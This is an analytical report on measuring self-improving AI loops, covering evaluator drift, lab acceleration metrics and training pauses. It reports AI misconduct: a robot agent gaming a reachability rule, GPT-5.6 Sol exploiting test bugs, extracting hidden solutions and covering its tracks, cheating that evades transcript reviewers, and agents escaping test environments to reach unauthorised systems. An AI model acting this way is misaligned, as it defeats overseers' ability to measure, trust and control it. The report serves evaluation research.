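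Every change to a skill had to pass physical tests in simulation. The harness first replayed the recorded failure with the new code. It then compared the old and new versions in paired trials on fresh scenes and on a held-out task that the agent writing the code never saw (moving an item from a cabinet to the counter). The loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts.

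One of the evaluators counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The agent's approach skill learned to park the robot so that the object was almost exactly on that boundary. The records include 276 successes at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the grasps that followed could not reach the object. The held-out task did little to prevent this, because it involved moving different objects but used the same rule for what counts as reachable.

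The agent had optimised the rule it was given, without setting out to cheat. Its description of the robot omitted the torso lift that would have made the top shelf reachable. Wang counted 34 requests from the agent for better information about the robot's actuators, which were a sign of the problem.

Parking on the boundary was one of several obstacles. The repair log lists a more realistic reachability evaluator after round 37, but the fridge task still failed in all 86 later rounds. In the last 20 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed because the robot could not identify the top shelf. Its perception models could find shelves but did not represent which one was on top, so the agent kept adding geometric rules that worked only from particular viewpoints.

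Because the task had so many steps, useful improvements to a single step also barely changed the final result. The chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. With 15 steps at 80% each, that chance is 3.5%. Raising one step to 90% makes it 4.0%, so a 10-point gain on one step adds less than half a point overall. In the later rounds, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step, so the loop gathered little evidence about the others. This may be why 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned perception.

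Some tests were also too weak. Between rounds 40 and 65, the loop accepted 22 changes that neither won nor lost a single paired comparison. When the harness later reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 gave a different result from the first run. The definition of task success was unreliable too. The robot succeeded 14 times at moving an object to the sink, but an intermediate step had failed in nine of those attempts, and some objects just fell in.

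People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change. This was one run with no control group, and the harness, the agents' underlying model and the robot's perception models all changed during it. The run can show how each failure occurred, but not how much each contributed.

*ReSkill* (2026) describes a robot loop that tests each candidate as a complete task program before adopting it. Average success across ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. Because these scores come from the layouts used for development and the tasks differ from Wang's, the comparison doesn't prove that full-task testing made the difference. The whole task still needs checking, because in one task 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed every local check.

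### How a time limit can hide a decline

An evaluator can measure something exactly and still approve a series of harmful changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tests with a time limit, which most agent benchmarks have. In the paper's model, the limited score counts the tasks a system solves in time, and the true score counts all the tasks it would eventually solve.

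A hypothetical benchmark has ten tasks, each with a ten-minute limit. The initial system solves them all but takes twelve minutes on each. Every update makes the system fast on one slow task and causes it to fail another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
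| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A promotion rule that judged the limited score perfectly would accept all five updates, even though the true score fell by half. The example has no noise, so a stricter statistical test would not help. It also has no agent trying to cheat on the evaluation.

The proof shows that such a series can exist, but not how often real loops produce one. Whether the decline matters also depends on how the agent is used. Version 5 is better than version 0 for someone who needs an answer within ten minutes, but much worse for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

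The developer can fix this by keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a 15-minute limit, version 2 would score 8 and the initial system 10, so the developer could go back. If each round tests one candidate, repeating the test every tenth round with four times the time limit adds at most 40% to the evaluation time. The longer test still misses anything that takes longer than its limit.

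Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall when the improver adapts to the re-evaluation schedule. An improver that can predict which rounds will use the longer test might preserve slow abilities only for those rounds.

### Three scores for one model

Deliberate exploitation can make a measure of progress almost unusable even when the testers detect it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions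 and tried to cover its tracks.

The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts. Research & Development World reports all three results.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 | This removes the data for several long tasks |
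| Count as success | over 270 hours | Exploiting a flaw doesn't show that the model can do the task |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. At the lowest, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At the highest, it could handle work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

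The spread is so wide partly because the tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day. Any estimate much longer than a day is extrapolated and depends heavily on the longest tasks, so reclassifying a few of those results can change it by a large factor. On an ordinary benchmark the effect is smaller but can still exceed a typical gain. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks legitimately, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those 20 tasks are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success.

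Counting cheating as failure is probably the safest choice for a promotion rule, because cheating then doesn't improve a version's chance of being kept. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model might be, because it can understate what the model could do without cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so it may omit relevant information, although the published finding is hardly favourable to OpenAI.

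### What the defences can and can't prevent

Hidden test sets reduce overfitting to particular tasks, but they do much less to prevent a system from exploiting a flaw in the grading rule that applies to every task. A coding model whose code fails on empty inputs will still pass the hidden tests if they also omit empty inputs. Hidden tests also become less useful as the loop reuses them, though this happens more slowly if the evaluator returns only its decision and not the scores.

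Hiding the grader's code has a similar limit. Moser and colleagues prove that every automatic gate that always reaches a decision fails on some candidate program. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. An improver that can't see the gate's code can't build this candidate directly, but the candidate still exists, and the improver may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't guarantee correct decisions either.

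This is a worst-case result about programs with no time limit, so gates could still work well on the candidates a real loop produces. Limiting the candidate's running time also blocks this particular trick, because running the gate takes longer than the candidate is allowed. But the decline in the ten-task example could still happen under such a limit.

Isolating the grader means running it where the system can't read or change it. This protects the answer keys, the test code and the recorded scores, and addresses some of the behaviour that METR found in Sol. Isolation doesn't stop a system from exploiting flaws through its normal output. Wang's coding agents worked in restricted containers, and only people could edit the evaluators, but the robot could still satisfy the reachability rule by parking in the right place.

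Null controls, such as rerunning the loop with shuffled feedback, show how much of a gain comes from luck and repeated selection. Only 17 of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census reported one, though the AI assistant may have missed some. A null control can miss gaming, because an improver given shuffled feedback never learns which behaviour raises the score and so cannot discover a flaw in the evaluator. If the real loop gains ten points and the null loop gains two, the other eight may be genuine improvement, exploitation or both.

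Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did and wrote, can reveal exploitation that the final score doesn't show. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But reading long transcripts is slow, and a reviewer may miss an exploit or mistake an unusual solution for one. A model can also write reasoning that doesn't reveal what it is doing.

Using the transcripts to decide which versions to keep can also favor cheating that reviewers miss. Suppose two versions of a model each solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheat on 20. Reviewers catch 90% of the first version's cheating but only 60% of the second's, and count what they catch as failure. The first version scores 52% and the second 58%, so the loop promotes the one whose cheating is harder to spot. Reviewers can keep some transcript checks free of this selection pressure by using them only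 to audit the loop, not to choose versions.

A model's internal activity might help evaluators detect deception when its written reasoning is misleading. Jaiswal found that a signal computed from this activity was stronger across the false claims in a deceptive answer than in a truthful one. But Jaiswal had instructed the models to lie about known facts, so the result may not apply to an agent that finds an exploit on its own and conceals it.

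Transcripts also helped Wang find mistakes in the harness. When an agent declined to change a skill and explained why, the explanation often pointed to a real bug in an evaluator or test. Discarding those refusals as failed attempts would have lost some of the best evidence about what to repair.

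## Evaluators that change along with the model

In Wang's robot loop, only people could repair the evaluators. Other loops update their evaluators automatically as the model improves, to keep the feedback useful. The drawback is criterion drift, where scores change across rounds because the evaluator changed rather than the model.

The approach goes back to self-rewarding language models in 2024. Such a model grades several of its own answers, then trains to prefer the highest-graded one over the lowest-graded. The same weights are used to write and grade answers, so every round of training also changes the judge. Meta-rewarding models, from the same year, grade their own judgments as well. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, warn that a judge trained on its own labels may reinforce its biases.

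### The case for updating and the case against

The argument for updating the evaluator is that a fixed one may eventually give the loop nothing useful to learn from. The loop learns only from differences between scores, and a model judge can tell answers apart only up to some level of quality. If the improving model reaches that level, the differences in score no longer reflect quality.

J-Zero's training method shows why this matters. The model writes several answers to the same task, and the strength with which training favours each one is

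(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If five answers all score 0.9, none is favoured and the model learns nothing from them. If the scores range from 0.900 to 0.904 only because of noise, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences to the usual size, and the model trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, observed this kind of saturation when they used the same model reviewer throughout a search. The agents wrote scientific papers, and by the end the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so it could no longer help the search choose between writers.

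The argument is weaker for verifiers. A proof checker can still tell a valid proof from an invalid one as the prover improves. If the theorems become too easy, the developer can replace them and keep the checker. A model judge may also saturate because the developer chose a weak one, and a stronger fixed judge would then postpone the problem.

The main argument against updating the evaluator is that scores from different evaluators are not on the same scale. A more lenient evaluator gives an unchanged model a higher score. Chen and colleagues point out that a development curve can therefore rise only because the criterion changed.

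A second objection is that the evaluator may come to favour the system it grades. This can happen only if the evaluator learns from the system's outputs or from earlier selections, and nothing outside the loop corrects its mistakes. For example, if a judge accepts confident but wrong answers and then trains on the answers it accepted, it may accept such wrong answers even more often.

Keeping a fixed evaluator only for measurement answers the first objection, because a changing evaluator can still guide the loop. A fixed evaluator that doesn't share the same bias can also reveal the favouritism, but it doesn't prevent it.

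### Separating model change from evaluator change

Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved versions of a system with different versions of the evaluator, under identical test conditions. In the simplest case, two evaluators each score the same two models, giving four scores.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Evaluator change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 71 | 11 |
| New model | 64 | 75 | 11 |
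| Model change | 4 | 4 | |

A loop that scored each model with the evaluator of its own round would report a rise from 60 to 75. Of those 15 points, 4 come from the model and 11 from the evaluator. If J₁ and J₂ are the evaluators and M₁ and M₂ the models, the calculation is

J₂(M₂) − J₁(M₁) = [J₁(M₂) − J₁(M₁)] + [J₂(M₂) − J₁(M₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model under the old evaluator, and the second is the effect of changing the evaluator for the new model. The developer could also calculate the model's effect under the new evaluator and the evaluator's effect for the old model. Here, both calculations give 4 points for the model and 11 for the evaluator. This agreement doesn't prove that the model improved by 4 points, because the two evaluators may share an error.

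If the new evaluator instead gives the new model 80, the reported rise is 20 points. The change in the model accounts for 4 of those points under the old evaluator but 9 under the new one. No single way of dividing the rise between the model and the evaluator is correct, because 5 of the points appear only when the new evaluator scores the new model. The developer should report both estimates, because their average, 6.5, doesn't show that they differ.

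Part of a disagreement may be due to chance. In the earlier example with 500 test tasks, each measured gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so two independent estimates would typically differ by about 2 points and occasionally by 4.

If luck can't explain the disagreement, the four scores still don't reveal its cause. The scores 60, 64, 71 and 80 are compatible with two very different histories:

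| | A better model and a sharper judge | No better model and a more gullible judge |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, old and new model | 70%, 80% | 50%, 50% |
| Correct answers the old judge accepts | 72% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the old judge accepts | 32% from both models | 30% from the old model, 38% from the new |
| Correct answers the new judge accepts | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong answers the new judge accepts | 8% from both models | 42% from the old model, 60% from the new |

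The true gain is 10 points in the first history, so both estimates are too low, and zero in the second, so both are too high. The true gain can therefore fall outside even a range of 4 to 9 points. To tell the histories apart, people have to label a sample of answers from both models, or a program has to check them.

If the model's score rises under one evaluator and falls under the other, the loop has not shown an improvement. The new evaluator's score should not take precedence by default, because the test is meant to check whether that evaluator is reliable. The old evaluator may have saturated, so its score may be wrong too. Keeping the old model is safer until labelled answers show which evaluator is right.

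### J-Zero: training the judge inside the loop

J-Zero, from August 2026, trains a challenger, a solver and a judge in turn. The challenger writes tasks and gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks. The loop keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, and the solver then trains to raise its scores on them. The judge stays frozen while the other two train.

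The judge then trains on pairs of answers. To avoid relying on the judge's own scores, Chu and colleagues infer which answer is better from how the loop produced it. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct one.

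For a task x with preferred answer y⁺ and other answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)),

where J is the judge's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the judge scores the preferred answer further above the other.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumed labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first iteration, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels on solver–challenger pairs but only 21.1% of those on the combined answers. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, only about 55% of its labels were right by this measure, barely better than chance. From the fourth iteration, the combined answers won more than half of their comparisons, and later about 70% to 80%, while the match rate on solver–challenger pairs fell to about 66%.

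The solver still improved substantially. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and three open-ended ones.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with an updated judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The frozen judge accounts for most of the gain on checkable tasks, and updating it added another 1.66 points. On open-ended tasks, updating it added 4.44 of the 11.23 points gained. The solver's progress levelled off after about three iterations with the frozen judge but continued through all ten with the updated judge, which fits the argument that a fixed judge saturates.

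Several details weaken the result. Chu and colleagues used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop and which version to report, so these scores also guided development. Two other language models graded the open-ended answers. AlpacaEval, one of the three benchmarks for these answers, accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain on open-ended tasks. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, J-Zero gained only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

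The judge also started as an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle therefore applies to the loop but not to the judge's earlier training.

### What the judge's outside test can show

Chu and colleagues also tested the judge after every iteration on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs from outside the loop. Its accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain came mainly from the hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on these pairs and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on the easy ones.

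This is good evidence that training inside the loop did not damage the judge's general ability, and that polished style misled it less often on these pairs. It doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong about the solver's latest answers. In Zhou's experiment, that error rate rose even though the judge stayed fixed.

RM-Bench can't detect a uniform shift in the judge's scores either. Adding the same amount to every score preserves the order of each pair, so accuracy stays the same. J-Zero's training loss also stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. The judge's average score could therefore rise from one iteration to the next without any improvement in the solver or the judge. Such a shift does little harm to the solver's training, which also uses score differences, but it makes the judge's average score useless as a record of progress.

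The comparison with the frozen judge is better evidence about decisions inside the loop, because the updated judge led to a better solver on tasks with checkable answers. It is still indirect, however. A direct test would have people label pairs of answers from the current solver, then compare the old and new judges against those labels.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: a gate for new evaluators

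The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first described in June 2026, tests each new evaluator before it takes over. The system searches over many versions of a codebase, each containing agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the work, and a meta-agent that edits the code. An edit can therefore improve a paper writer, a reviewer or code that both use. The language model's weights do not change.

The search runs in epochs, and one frozen evaluator grades all the work in each epoch. At the end of each epoch, the search compares that evaluator with its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known labels. For paper reviewers, the anchor contains real papers and the decisions to accept or reject them. For proof graders, it contains human grades. For code reviewers, it contains patches labeled by whether people accepted them or whether they passed tests.

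The search allows for luck by ranking evaluators on a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For an evaluator with S correct judgments and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. An evaluator with 9 correct judgments out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73 and ranks higher. If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays in place.

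If a challenger wins, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because the old and new scores are on different scales. It keeps the agents and their saved work, and the new evaluator rescores that work when the search returns to it.

Comparing evaluators on every anchor item would guarantee that each replacement scores higher on the anchor than the evaluator it replaces. If each score is instead an estimate that may be off by up to η, a new evaluator could be up to 2η worse than the old one, so an error of 3 points allows a loss of 6. Both guarantees apply only to the anchor. Reusing the same labelled examples at every checkpoint also risks overfitting to them.

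In some searches, the evaluator also changes. Iacob and colleagues test the next reviewer partly on generated papers that the previous reviewer accepted, and reward it for rejecting them. Half of its score is accuracy on real papers that should be accepted, a quarter is accuracy on real papers that should be rejected, and a quarter is the rejection rate on the generated papers.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of generated ones. Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting self-preference bias. However, similar acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are similar in quality, and no person judged the generated papers. On held-out human papers, the reviewer's accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

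### Results against frozen evaluators

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators do not change.

| Task | HGM-H | Red Queen | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | tests on 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, shorter coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | tests on 166 tasks |
| Papers accepted, at similar search cost | 21.8% | 38.8% | 100 papers per writer, four model reviewers |
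| Best prover's average grade, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three model graders |

The coding gains are two more tasks solved on DeepSWE and three more on Polyglot, with one search per system. HGM-H also used only the benchmark's tests to guide its coder, while the Red Queen search added a code reviewer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether replacing the reviewer helped more than adding a fixed one would have.

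The paper-writing result is larger, and it shows how much scores depend on the evaluator. The four reviewers accepted between 1% and 64% of the HGM-H writer's papers. All four accepted more of the Red Queen writer's papers, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Without the reviewer from the Red Queen search, the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 42.0%, so that reviewer's preferences alone do not explain the gain. But all four reviewers are models and may share other biases.

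Leaving out the grader that evolved with the prover lowers the Red Queen prover's average proof score to 4.03, compared with 3.60 for HGM-H and 4.08 for a hand-designed prover. In a separate experiment, the best prover scored 3.60 when the search replaced evaluators and 2.64 when it didn't, but the 95% intervals overlapped.

The most useful check comes from the DeepSWE search, where Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer verdict with the patch's test result. Every replacement reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches, even though their anchor scores had risen. One scored higher on the anchor than its predecessor (0.36 vs. 0.22) but also accepted a larger share of failing patches (92% vs. 82%). The two reviewers judged different patches, so this doesn't prove that the later one was worse, but its higher anchor score clearly didn't make it useful.

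The last reviewer scored 0.48 and did distinguish passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewer had accepted 85% and 89%. The search had produced its best coder after three of the 11 replacements, when the reviewers still accepted nearly everything, so better judgment by the reviewer is unlikely to explain the coding gain. Edits to shared code may have contributed, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both the coder and the reviewer used.

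### Keeping scores comparable

A gate like the Red Queen's makes successive evaluators comparable, because they are all scored on the same labelled test. As Chen and colleagues note, it doesn't make the work that different evaluators grade comparable. If one reviewer accepts 40% of a writer's papers and its more accurate successor accepts 30% of the next writer's, either writer could be the better one. Iacob and colleagues therefore used a separate panel to compare the final writers.

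Gong and colleagues recommend keeping earlier reference tests when the evaluator changes. A fixed reference may miss new kinds of failure, so developers also need to add tests. Running each new test on saved versions of the system shows whether a failure appeared with the latest update or was already there and the old tests missed it.

Rescoring only the previous model version each time the evaluator changes saves work, but the errors add up. If ten such comparisons each have an independent standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of their total is about 4.5 points. Scoring the first and last versions with the same evaluator avoids this build-up. To do this, developers need to save the old evaluator, with its instructions and settings, as well as the models. If the evaluator is a commercial model that its provider may change or withdraw, they need a reference evaluator that they control.

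Permission to propose a new evaluator should also be separate from permission to install it. Gong and colleagues argue that approval must come from an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. The Red Queen search partly follows this rule. Its meta-agent can rewrite the reviewers and even its own instructions, but it can't edit the scoring code or see the validation results. J-Zero has no approval step, so each newly trained judge automatically replaces the previous one. An approval step would have been especially useful in the first iteration, when the training labels were barely better than chance.

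The DeepSWE result suggests that the approval test should include the system's own recent work, labeled by people or executable checks. Developers also need a record of which decisions each evaluator influenced. The Red Queen search attaches this information to every score, so it can erase the affected scores when it replaces an evaluator. It doesn't remove the agents that those scores helped to create, so a developer who finds a serious flaw in an old evaluator still has to retest those that remain.

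## How AI laboratories measure and halt their own loops

AI laboratories run a larger loop, in which researchers set priorities, AI agents write code and run experiments, and each finished model helps build the next. Repeating a whole round from the same starting point would cost far too much, so audited reruns and full swap tests are impractical. Laboratories instead measure how much of the work AI does and how quickly their models improve. Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves, and people still decide how to respond to them.

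### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements: how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages, and a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5.

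| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People do most or all of it | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works with no person involved | none |

In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the evaluator was not independent of the system it rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

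The result depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. If the true shares were 71% at AL3 and 19% at AL4, and the raters wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the index would be 26%. The same error rate would have added less in February if Claude was collaborating on less of the work then, so some of the rise could come from rater error. To produce the whole 26% by mistake, the raters would have to misplace about 29% of the AL3 tasks, which is a large error, though some of the judges in Zhou's experiments had higher error rates.

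Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the models' ratings. It would also need to use the same version of the rater for both months, to rule out criterion drift.

Even an accurate index doesn't measure how fast the loop runs. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely change the pace if people still did the tasks that delay all the others.

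In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it went ahead. According to Mint, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sends about 50 to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, so people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. The first monitor can stop individual actions, but neither system decides whether Anthropic trains another model.

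### The threshold of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company treats this as a sustained doubling, due to AI, of the pace of progress. A brief jump from one unusually good model would not count, and neither would a gain from more computing power.

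Estimating the acceleration takes two steps. The first is to compare how fast a capability index rose before and after a chosen date. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. The second is to estimate how much of the speedup AI caused, by examining other possible causes and asking staff how much AI helps them.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the card a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That lower bound doesn't rule out a speedup of 2 times, so a conclusion based on it also needs judgment.

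An outside assessment of Anthropic by METR followed in November. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

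These findings don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If progress without AI would have continued at the old rate, and AI caused a share s of the increase, then

acceleration attributable to AI = 1 + s × (ratio − 1).

| Measured ratio | AI caused 60% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

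The central estimate is below 2 even if AI caused the whole increase, while the top of the interval exceeds 2 if AI caused just over half of it. The ratio is also an average over about a year, and METR found that AI's contribution was growing, so the current pace may be higher. Progress without AI might also have slowed, in which case AI contributed more than the formula implies.

People who know the evidence well have reached different positions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces,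 he promised a report from Anthropic on where it stands against the policy.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. Anthropic had several unreleased models more capable than its public ones. thezvi notes that including the most recent of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Without them, someone could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The index is also limited, since METR's estimate applies to "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Models may be improving more slowly at work whose goals are unclear.

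Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, though such estimates may be badly calibrated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

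AI can speed up individuals much more than it speeds up the company as a whole. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work together would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half would then limit further acceleration, although METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. The assessment is an outside audit of Anthropic's claims, but readers have to trust the auditor. METR did criticise Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report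 from August "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reports.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI tracks progress by the kind of work its agents can do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, an automated research intern. The company uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows people to intervene, so it is easier to meet than the name may suggest.

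Much of the supporting evidence measures activity. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Among researchers running experiments, the number of experiments per person was also at a record high. But OpenAI's available compute had grown as well, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

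Task success is a more direct measure. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups. But in the last six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Those tasks are also shorter than the definition of an intern requires, which is a few days.

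The results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The treatment of these tasks affects the score, as did the treatment of cheating attempts in METR's test of Sol, so a change in the share of uncertain outcomes could look like a change in ability.

The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he was looking at the same kind of data, both readings could be right, because researchers were giving agents harder tasks over time. Suppose success rises from 80% to 85% on short tasks and from 40% to 50% on long ones, while long tasks grow from a quarter of the total to half. Overall success then falls from 70% to 67.5%, even though the agents improved on both. Success rates within each group measure ability better than the overall rate, provided the tasks in each group stay equally hard.

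None of these measurements determines what happens next. OpenAI states that people set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced.

### What has stopped training and release

Both companies halted some of their work in 2026. In most of the incidents involved, agents got past the restrictions of a training or test environment and reached systems they had no permission to use.

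| Decision | What prompted it | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model (reported in July) | Failures during use that earlier evaluations had missed | Incident |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (announced in August) | A security incident in July | Incident |
| OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra (August) | Preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities | Test evidence and staff judgment |
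| OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold (August) | A need for more evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Staff judgment |
| Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks (August) | Security incidents during its own tests | Probably incidents |
| OpenAI paused training of its latest models (September) | An agent that reached the internet, and possibly earlier incidents | Incident |
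| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A failure to meet its safety standards in time | Staff judgment of test results |

The August restrictions on Astra come closest to a decision triggered by a metric. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "Critical" cyber capabilities. But staff acted without waiting for a definite result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and concludes only that Astra may meet the threshold.

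The July pause shows why a laboratory can't rely on its existing tests alone. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The new evaluations can show whether those failures return, but they give weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen.

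All of these decisions concerned safety. No public document shows a laboratory stopping the development of a leading model because an automated rule detected a plateau, or letting an automated evaluator decide whether to continue.

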